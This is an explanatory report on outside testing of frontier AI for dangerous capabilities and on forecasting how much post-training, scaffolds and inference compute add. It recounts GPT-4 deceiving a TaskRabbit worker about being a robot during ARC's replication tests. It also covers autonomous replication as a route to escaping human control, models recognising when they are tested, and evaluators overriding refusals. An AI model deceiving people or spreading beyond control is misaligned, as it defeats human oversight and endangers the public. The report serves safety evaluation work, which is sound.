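# Outside tests of dangerous AI capabilities and forecasts of what further post-training will add

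## What outside evaluators test for, and how it began in 2023

In third-party evaluations of dangerous capabilities, people outside the company that built an AI model test it for abilities that could lead to severe harm. They test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Evaluators ask, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, operate for long periods without human supervision, or carry out AI research by itself. Developers can use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and governments and the public can use them to check what developers report.

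A model can go on improving after such a test. Its developer may train it further or connect it to new tools, and users find better ways of prompting it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the early example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it could already perform significantly better when made to reason step by step. Anyone who keeps relying on a test result is therefore making a forecast, stated or not, of what later work will add.

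### Why a developer's own tests may not suffice

Developers have advantages in testing their own models that outsiders lack. Shevlane and colleagues, a group of 21 that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that nothing can replace internal evaluation. Company researchers know the model's design and can work on it more deeply than outsiders who use it through an API, an interface that lets other programs send text to the model and receive its replies.

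But a company that tests its own models has a conflict of interest, because finding a dangerous capability may force it to delay a product while its rivals ship theirs. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a developer could train a model on the tests themselves, either by accident or to pass an audit, and they compared the deliberate case to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They suggested that developers and auditors keep some tests private. METR, the nonprofit that grew out of the first outside testing team, once said on its home page that the decision to develop or release an AI that brings a significant risk of global catastrophe cannot lie with its maker alone.

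Expertise is another reason to use outside evaluators. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several respondents said that outside assessors could catch problems that internal teams miss. But some questioned whether evaluation firms knew enough about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and some feared conflicts of interest or "rubber stamps". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. Those limits raise the chance that a test misses an ability the model has (a false negative), so an outside test can be weaker than the developer's own even when it is more independent.

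### Capabilities, threat models and thresholds

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could enable severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (including a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption.

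Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Under that rule, an evaluator can measure what a model can do without considering what it tends to do.

A threat model is a specified route by which a capability would lead to harm. A usable one names an actor, the obstacle that stops that actor today, and the part of that obstacle the AI would remove. OpenAI's testers applied this reasoning to weapons. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on that model's tests and safeguards, a weapon-maker needs not only information but also materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing often make hard to get. So the testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines,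 and found that it shortened some research by several hours without loss of accuracy. A standing weakness of this method is that evaluators can test only for routes somebody has thought of.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or another stated response. Some policies also set a lower threshold as a warning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose policy includes an "alert threshold". When a model reaches it, the developer promises to assess how close the model is to the capability threshold, with internal and outside experts "as needed". The review found nothing in that policy about third parties vetting the test methods themselves.

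### The evaluators

Nonprofits, companies and government institutes all do this work, and they live on different kinds of money.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on a computer, up to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might act against human intentions and whether anyone would notice. Most of its funding comes from donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it a significant amount of free access to their models.

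Apollo Research tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. In January 2026 it changed from a nonprofit project to a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal form includes a public mission. At the time, Apollo Research (2026) named the venture investors behind its new product arm and said that philanthropy would still support its governance work and some of its research.

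SecureBio tests models on biology that could matter for biological weapons, mainly with its Virology Capabilities Test. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, lists that test in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* as one of the projects it supported through the AI Safety Fund. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has also paid for some of SecureBio's AI work.

Irregular, an Israeli company formerly known as Pattern Labs, runs simulated attacks to find out how useful a model would be to a hacker. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that its money comes from investors and contracts, including contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular is therefore paid by companies whose models it tests, the arrangement that worried some of the surveyed experts.

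The UK's AI Security Institute, which receives £66 million of public money a year, tests models before and after release for cyber misuse, autonomy, weak safeguards and influence on people's views, among other things. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a federally funded unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests for capabilities that affect national security. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The news site MeriTalk reported that in May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

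### What has to stay under the threshold

All of these organisations face the same arithmetic when somebody asks whether a model is below a threshold. It is below only if

measured capability + later uplift + measurement error < threshold.

Measured capability is what the testers got the model to do. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it takes prompting, tools, extra computation, and sometimes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The result also depends heavily on the scaffold, the program around a model that lets it use tools and act in many steps. Later uplift is what post-training enhancements, meaning any techniques that improve a model after its initial large training run, will add to the measured capability. Anyone who tried harder could get part of that uplift on the day of the test, and this part is called the elicitation gap.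 Measurement error includes chance, which matters when a test has few tasks, and the imperfect match between test tasks and real-world ones.

Suppose a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Evaluators measure 30%. They expect better scaffolds and further training to add at most 12 percentage points before the next test, and they allow 5 points for error. The total is 47%, so the model counts as below the threshold. Now suppose the uplift turns out to be 20 points. The total is then 55%, and the developer may be running a model above the threshold with safeguards meant for a weaker one, even though the test was accurate. (Real gains don't add up so neatly, since the same scaffold may help one model much more than another.) The developer's safety margin is the gap between the measured figure and the threshold, here 20 points,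 and the dispute is about how large that gap needs to be.

The margin between a test result and a danger threshold sometimes needs to be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If the threshold had been 50%, the first result would have been 45 points below it, and the change of scaffold alone would have taken the model past it.

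Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited all of its abilities. They allow a partial exception for human misuse. If evaluators are better than the likely attackers at eliciting abilities, their failure to find a dangerous one is some evidence that attackers would fail too. They doubt that the evaluations of 2024 met that standard. They do not extend the exception to a misaligned model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had elicited.

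### Three things a forecast may cover

"Later uplift" is also ambiguous about who does the improving, and to which model.

One forecast concerns outsiders who have the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), either because they stole them or because the developer published them. They can fine-tune the model, train away its refusals and build any scaffold they like, with no monitoring or deadline, and the developer cannot take the weights back. To learn what they could achieve, evaluators have to make a serious attempt at the same things first, with at least as much skill and money as the expected attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. If the weights leak, attackers and evaluators start with essentially the same access to the model.

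Forecasting how a developer will improve a model already in service requires different evidence, namely the gains from earlier updates and the company's plans for the next ones. Outsiders can rarely see those plans, so they depend on developer assurances, which are statements about the model or its training that they cannot check. But the forecast need not reach far ahead, because the developer can have the model tested again. Shevlane and colleagues recommended evaluating any update that might increase risk, including wider access to tools, before its launch, and repeating the whole process for heavily changed models.

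Forecasting the next model's abilities is even harder, because the model does not exist yet. Evaluators have to extrapolate from earlier and smaller models, or test the new one at intervals while it trains. They usually hope that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear first and give warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that the precursor and the dangerous ability may arrive together, for instance because a single improvement produces both, or so close together that no scheduled test falls between them. Shevlane and colleagues also noted that some abilities appear only at larger scale.

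There may be good evidence that a model is "far from the threshold" when casual users work with it this year, but almost no evidence that the same holds for someone who steals it or for the successor model. The first outside testers of a frontier model took some care to separate these claims.

### The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe it before release. They included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, became independent in December 2023 as METR. Shevlane and colleagues report that the team tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. METR lists this work under the date 17 March 2023.

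The threat model was a system that escapes human control by spreading. The team's fuller account, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and broke it into four parts. The system would have to make money, use it to obtain computing power, install and improve its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and recognise when a strategy was failing and switch to another. The team chose this ability because other limits become hard to set once a system has it, since one would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over years. They deliberately did not require that the system be able to steal its own weights from its developer, so that the threshold could still limit the estimated risk if the weights had already leaked.

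OpenAI's system card describes tests that ARC ran on GPT-4 before its release. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies and make itself harder to stop. In one task that became famous, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its prompted reasoning that it should not reveal what it was, then claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker supplied the answer. This was one step in a long chain, and ARC found the model ineffective at the chain as a whole.

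ARC had access to several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, and it never had the final version that OpenAI deployed. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to the limits ARC had observed, such as a longer context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) and, in some cases, better problem-solving. OpenAI wrote that judging the final version reliably would require further experiments with that version and with fine-tuning by ARC, but it released GPT-4 before these were done.

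Kinniment and colleagues later filled one of the two gaps. They built four agents, two of which ran on the GPT-4 that OpenAI had put on its API on 14 March 2023. One of these had a bare scaffold, and the other had a scaffold that let it browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of itself. The third agent ran on the early GPT-4 and the fourth on Claude version 1.3. At each step the model could write out its thinking before naming an action, which the scaffold carried out, adding the result to the model's next prompt. The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to fine-tuning another language model to handle longer texts. All were meant to be easier than autonomous replication, so an agent that could replicate autonomously should manage most or all of them, and failure on them would be evidence that an agent could not.

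A human overseer watched each run, checked actions with real-world effects and sometimes simulated their results. Both models had been trained to refuse unethical requests. The overseer overrode refusals, for example by replacing "I cannot complete this task" with a sentence announcing a plan, because the aim was to measure ability and someone who stole a model could remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

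The agents did poorly. Of the 48 runs, one for each agent on each task, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the day's most-read BBC stories. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. The most ambitious of these was to obtain a consenting student's Harvard login with a phishing email. The agent running on the released GPT-4 researched a different person of the same name, drafted a plausible invitation, built an unconvincing copy of the login page, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site. It took more than a hundred actions, with almost no human help apart from overriding its refusals.

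The authors judged the agents "far from capable" of autonomous replication, and thought it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning could come close. The evidence for that claim is decent. Each agent tried each task only once, so the exact scores mean little, but the agents failed at things much easier than autonomous replication, and only a great deal of bad luck could have hidden an ability that large.

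The researchers did not extend the claim to later versions, partly because the failures looked fixable. One agent ended more than half of its uncompleted tasks in a repetitive loop, and the researchers suspected that small changes in settings, fine-tuning or scaffold might affect such loops. They had built their own scaffolds with moderate effort, using publicly known techniques, in an area that had not yet received much research. The released GPT-4 also completed a few more tasks than the early version, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be helpful and harmless, not to be better at replicating. This result is only suggestive, because the early model also worked with a shorter context, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of context length.

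The tests set no upper limit on what people with the weights could get the models to do, since nobody had tried fine-tuning for the purpose. They indicated which way OpenAI's and Anthropic's own later improvements would change the models' abilities, but not by how much. Kinniment and colleagues were firmest about the next generation. If developers scaled up effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) a hundredfold, the 2023 results would give no good assurance that the new models could not replicate, unless someone also tested them partway through training. They knew of no evidence that scores on tests like theirs rise smoothly with scale, so they could not extrapolate from the existing scores.

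## Measuring what post-training adds to a finished model (2023 to 2024)

The testers of 2023 expected later work to improve GPT-4 and Claude, but they had no figure for how much. Other researchers had published many techniques for improving a finished model, each tested on some benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks). Nobody could compare those results directly, because a gain of ten percentage points on a school mathematics test is not the same amount of progress as a gain of ten on a general knowledge quiz.

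### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such results into a common unit, training compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Larger training runs make models better at most tasks. So for any enhancement one can ask how much larger the run would have had to be to bring the same improvement. The answer is the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain, and it takes four steps to work out:

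1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with a web browser does as well as a browserless model trained with five times the compute, the browser's gain is 5. The definition assumes that developers trained all the models "compute-optimally", with the mix of model size and training data that gives the best performance for a given amount of compute.

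Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they relied on published results that fitted these steps. One came from Karl Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 work on school mathematics problems. Cobbe's team fine-tuned a language model, which they called a verifier, to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A model with about 6 billion parameters, or weights, did better with a verifier than a model with 175 billion parameters did without one. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute differed only because of their size. Davidson and colleagues put that difference at a factor of 26, so the verifier's compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

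The figure was "more than" 26 because the small model had outperformed the large one. The large model would have needed still more training to match it, and nobody had trained a model big enough to show how much more. Many of the paper's figures are lower bounds for this reason. Where there were enough data, Davidson and colleagues instead fitted a line through the scores of models of different sizes and used it to estimate C′, but this method could give very misleading results. For one system that combined cleaner training data with a vote among many answers, it gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark. They called some of these estimates implausibly high.

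They sorted the enhancements into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a calculator or a browser. Prompting enhancements change the model's input, for instance by adding solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements organise the model's reasoning from outside or pass work between copies of it. Solution-choice enhancements generate many candidate answers and pick one, as the verifier does. Data enhancements supply more or better examples for fine-tuning. The table gives an example of each, with figures from Davidson and colleagues.

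| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: examples that show reasoning step by step | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
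| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions and reflects on its failures | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science benchmarks; over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

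Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. At 0.05% of that, a verifier for a model of the same size would cost about $25,000 in compute, which a university group or a criminal gang could afford. Some enhancements, however, require extra compute when the model is used rather than during training. In one coding project, a small model that made a million attempts at each problem beat a model that had 100 times its training compute but made only a thousand attempts.

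### Why the gains may not carry over or add up

Many enhancements help only with certain tasks, as a calculator does with arithmetic. One team taught a model to look up similar passages while it predicted text, which produced a gain of 43 on one collection of texts and almost nothing on two others. A gain can also be large because extra training does little for the task, which makes C′ enormous even if the enhancement brings only a modest improvement. Researchers may also prefer to publish results on the benchmarks where their method does best.

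The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on which models are used. The first estimate, a gain above 9, came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had trained on too little text for its size. This made extra training compute look less useful than it was, which inflated the estimated gain from prompting. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models and other benchmarks, seven of the eight gains fell between 1.2 and 2. The eighth was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The newer benchmarks also contained less mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning helps most, so the true gain for a given task could lie anywhere between the first estimate and the newer ones.

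Gains from separate techniques don't simply multiply when the techniques are combined. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, added six techniques to a model one after another. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining enhancements generally brings diminishing returns, but they had too few studies of combinations to check.

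The method often can't be applied to agents. A bare language model of any size can't run a program or browse a website, so no value of C′ exists, and the gain from putting the model in a scaffold is undefined. Evaluators who worry about autonomous replication care about these abilities, so they had to measure the gain on agent tasks directly.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR measured what post-training adds to a finished model. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing a faulty server, copying the behaviour of a simple web game, fine-tuning an image classifier and answering hard science questions using the web. The tasks did not test dangerous abilities, but METR hoped that gains on them would resemble gains on tests that do. It did not use the tasks in any of its own development work.

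OpenAI gave METR access to three versions of GPT-4: the raw model after initial training, the version released in March 2023, and the June 2023 update. METR put all three in the same basic scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code, so any difference between their scores would come from OpenAI's post-training. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. It first switched to OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling. Then it added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the last scaffold, the model proposed 8 possible actions at every step and a reward model chose among them. The reward model was a GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

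In the basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June version on 30±6% (the ranges are 95% confidence intervals). METR gives the increase as 26 percentage points and compares it to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's own work raised the score from 30±6% to 38±6%, but this increase was not statistically significant and might have been chance.

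METR concluded from the first number that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it. An evaluator who tested only the raw GPT-4 would have missed most of what it could do a few months later. METR tentatively concluded from the second number that it isn't easy to make a competently fine-tuned model much more capable. Two popular open-source agents even did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model.

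METR gave reasons to think its estimates were too high. It had picked tasks it expected to separate these agents, and it had included some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo succeeded at part of them. A broader mix of very easy and very hard tasks would have shown smaller differences. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. With more care, that model would have scored above 5%, which would have reduced the gain METR credited to OpenAI.

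Other weaknesses may have led METR to underestimate what post-training can add. OpenAI had presumably already trained GPT-4 for ordinary office and coding work, so abilities closer to the threat models might have had more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which allowed training on example answers but no reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) and probably changed only a small part of the model. Someone with the weights would have faced neither limit. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as using human demonstrations to fine-tune the model that proposes actions.

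The reasons to think the 8-point figure is too low seem stronger to me than the reasons to think it is too high, because they concern things that someone who stole the weights could do and METR could not.

An average over 195 tasks can also hide large gains on a few of them, like the one GPT-4 Turbo made on buffer overflows with the Naptime scaffold.

### From a test score to a time horizon

METR ran the experiment to inform an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause harm by acting autonomously. The protocol converts test results into a single number, and an evaluator can add an allowance for later gains in capability.

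The protocol groups tasks by the time a skilled human needs for them. Level 0 holds tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks of 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. Level 6, the last, runs from 64 to 256 hours and includes writing a worm that turns a network into a botnet. Evaluators run the model on every task, average its success rate within each level, and add up the seven averages. The sum is the model's own level, L. Its time horizon in hours is then

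H = 4^L / 60.

If a model succeeds at everything in levels 0, 1 and 2 and at nothing longer, L is 3 and H is 64 minutes, the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Real results don't have such a clean cutoff, and the formula lets successes on long tasks make up for failures on short ones. In one of METR's examples, a model scores 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero on the rest, which gives an L of about 3.3 and an H of 1.7 hours. METR warns against trusting the number when the pattern of results is odd, for example when a model fails many ten-minute tasks but completes some that take a month.

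The evaluator then raises the score to allow for whatever could happen before the next test, such as several months of better elicitation or, if the developer publishes the weights, fine-tuning by anyone, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. METR did not feel able to defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one "very conservative" bound: if the measured horizon is below one hour, keeping the weights, deploying the model or scaling it up as much as fourfold is unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm.

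Here is how the adjustment can matter. A model scores 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 on levels 0 to 4, and zero above. L is 2.6, and H is 37 minutes, comfortably under an hour. The evaluators expect later work to raise the scores to 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. L becomes 3.1, and H becomes 74 minutes. Half a level doubles the horizon wherever the model starts, because 4 to the power of one half is 2, and here it carries the model over the line. (METR's bound applies to the measured score and already leaves some room for later gains, so an evaluator who used both the bound and a full adjustment would be counting part of the uplift twice.)

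METR's 8 points look larger on this scale. If a model gained 8 points on each of the seven levels, L would rise by 0.56 and the horizon would slightly more than double. The real effect would be smaller for a model that already completes nearly all the short tasks and cannot complete the long ones. But the protocol doesn't include a measured conversion from elicitation effort to levels, which METR listed as future work.

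To decide when elicitation had gone far enough, METR asked whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better. If a developer's team worked for a month without large gains, METR counted that as moderately good evidence that nobody else would get huge gains without a large effort. The team might still have missed a simple trick, and progress across the field could later make a hard improvement easy.

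### An attempt to forecast the trend

Someone who steals or downloads a model can keep improving it for years, so the developer needs to know how fast the gains accumulate. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation. They added newer techniques to the list that Davidson and colleagues had compiled and sorted it by date.

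The researchers first reduced each gain to an estimate for an "average task". Web browsing, for instance, had a gain of about 20 on question answering, but they judged that it mattered for two of five important groups of tasks, so they counted it as 8. Then they guessed how well each technique combined with earlier ones of its kind. Solved examples in the prompt had a gain of 26 and chain of thought a gain of 3, but the two overlap, so the researchers raised the 3 to the power 0.5 before multiplying, which gave 45 instead of 78.

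They combined the five kinds in a similar way. They counted the largest gain in full, raised the second to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.6², and so on. Their final totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools, which give an overall gain of about 45,000. Using 0.3 instead of 0.6 gives about 1,200, and using 0.8 gives about 2.4 million. Lifland and his co-authors considered all of these values defensible.

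Their central estimate was that enhancements added a factor of 10 in compute-equivalent gain each year. The factor ranged from about 4 to about 40, depending on the same guessed constant. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously.

Lifland and colleagues found the data insufficient mainly because hardly anyone had published tests of several enhancements together on one fixed model. The papers they drew on used different base models, and newer enhancements tended to use more computation, so part of the apparent trend just reflected the extra computation. They also couldn't tell when the gains for an old model would run out. They thought it practically impossible, for example, to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming by post-training alone.

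They also came to doubt the compute-equivalent gain, especially over long periods, when "the same model with more compute" stops having a clear meaning. They advised running experiments with the base model held fixed and forecasting raw performance on benchmarks related to dangerous capabilities. Evaluators could have added a forecast gain in performance to a test score, which they can't do with a factor of 10 in hypothetical training compute.

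### Scaffolds and reinforcement learning, 2025 and 2026

Most later measurements of scaffolds found small gains, as METR did, but one found large gains. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models in a simple scaffold with outside developers' best agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For some time, a new model in a simple scaffold could not match the best agent built on the previous generation. The difference had shrunk by the time of the report, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders had yet to catch up with the newest models.

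By 2026 the choice among competent scaffolds made little difference to success rates. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models did no better than METR's default scaffolds, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports differences of 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, and all but the largest could have been chance. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per solved task, so a more efficient scaffold may still matter a good deal to an attacker with little money.

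Developers' own training continued to produce large gains. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first "reasoning model", trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), the research group Epoch AI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI fitted a curve of benchmark scores against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models to see where o1's score would fall. On a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute to match o1. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

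For Anthropic's models, Epoch AI found gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Roughly half came from the training and half from the trained model's longer reasoning. These numbers are based on few data points and on the guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Still, only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, though benchmarks disproportionately test the easily checked tasks at which reasoning models do best.

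According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model. An evaluator who predicted GPT-5's abilities from its training compute would have underestimated them.

### More computation at the time of use

The 2024 view was most clearly wrong about inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. METR had given its GPT-4 agents 500,000 tokens per task, and their scores had levelled off by that point. METR noted in its protocol that agents generally made poor use of much larger amounts.

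AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes tests in which AISI and Irregular ran older and newer models on their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the record grew too long. Older models gained less from the extra budget, while models released from November 2025 could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at that limit cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so almost any attacker could afford the same.

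AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for seven models on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps on a company network and one with 7 steps on an industrial control system. The gains in these attacks showed no sign of levelling off at the budgets tested.

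In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the institute expressed the effect as a time horizon, here the length of hacking task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A sevenfold increase would be 1.4 levels in METR's protocol, almost three times the half level in the example above. (The comparison is loose, since METR's protocol calculates the horizon differently.)

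AISI has a plausible explanation for why tight token budgets hide so much capability. The tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine the time horizon. No model completed the 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

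Hacking is a favourable case. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets on five other benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. They then averaged the gains relative to the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
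|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice; points on its own scale) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

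The gains on the two software benchmarks were tiny partly because the usual budgets were already generous. On HealthBench, however, the budget rose more than 600-fold and the score barely changed. The large gains also need some discounting. FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, and the researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of its many answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned after each answer whether it was correct, and 8.3 points when it did not. The higher figure is probably the better guide to the threat from hacking, because hackers can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

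McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large token budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Reinforcement learning and inference compute thus reinforce each other, because once a developer has trained a model to reason for longer, any user can get more ability from it by paying for more tokens. METR's 8 points were a fair measure of what moderate effort could add to GPT-4, whose agents soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens. The same 8 points would be a poor safety margin for a 2026 model on hacking tasks, especially if the evaluators had stopped it after half a million tokens.

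## How developers put forecasts into their safety policies (2023 to 2024)

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year, with substantial advice from ARC Evals, the team that became METR. The policy included a safety margin, but nobody had yet measured what the margin would have to cover. METR's experiment with GPT-4 came six months later.

Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. The company placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but pose no significant risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would need stronger protection against misuse, and security good enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal its weights. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach level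 3 before those measures were ready.

### Intervals, warning tests and a sixfold buffer

Anthropic's definition of level 3 allowed for later gains. It covered any model that could do something dangerous immediately or after post-training that cost less than 1% of the model's total training cost. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, so the limit for a similar model would be $500,000. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues later surveyed would fit within that limit, as would fine-tuning a model to stop refusing. But the definition counted only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, not those invented later.

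As a buffer, Anthropic designed "warning sign" tests that a model would pass at a somewhat lower level of ability than the one that worried the company. It aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two levels, and planned to repeat the tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. If a model just missed the warning level at one test and passed the next after a fourfold increase, its effective compute would still have to grow by another factor of 1.5 to reach the dangerous level. That would give Anthropic time to finish the tests and decide whether to pause.

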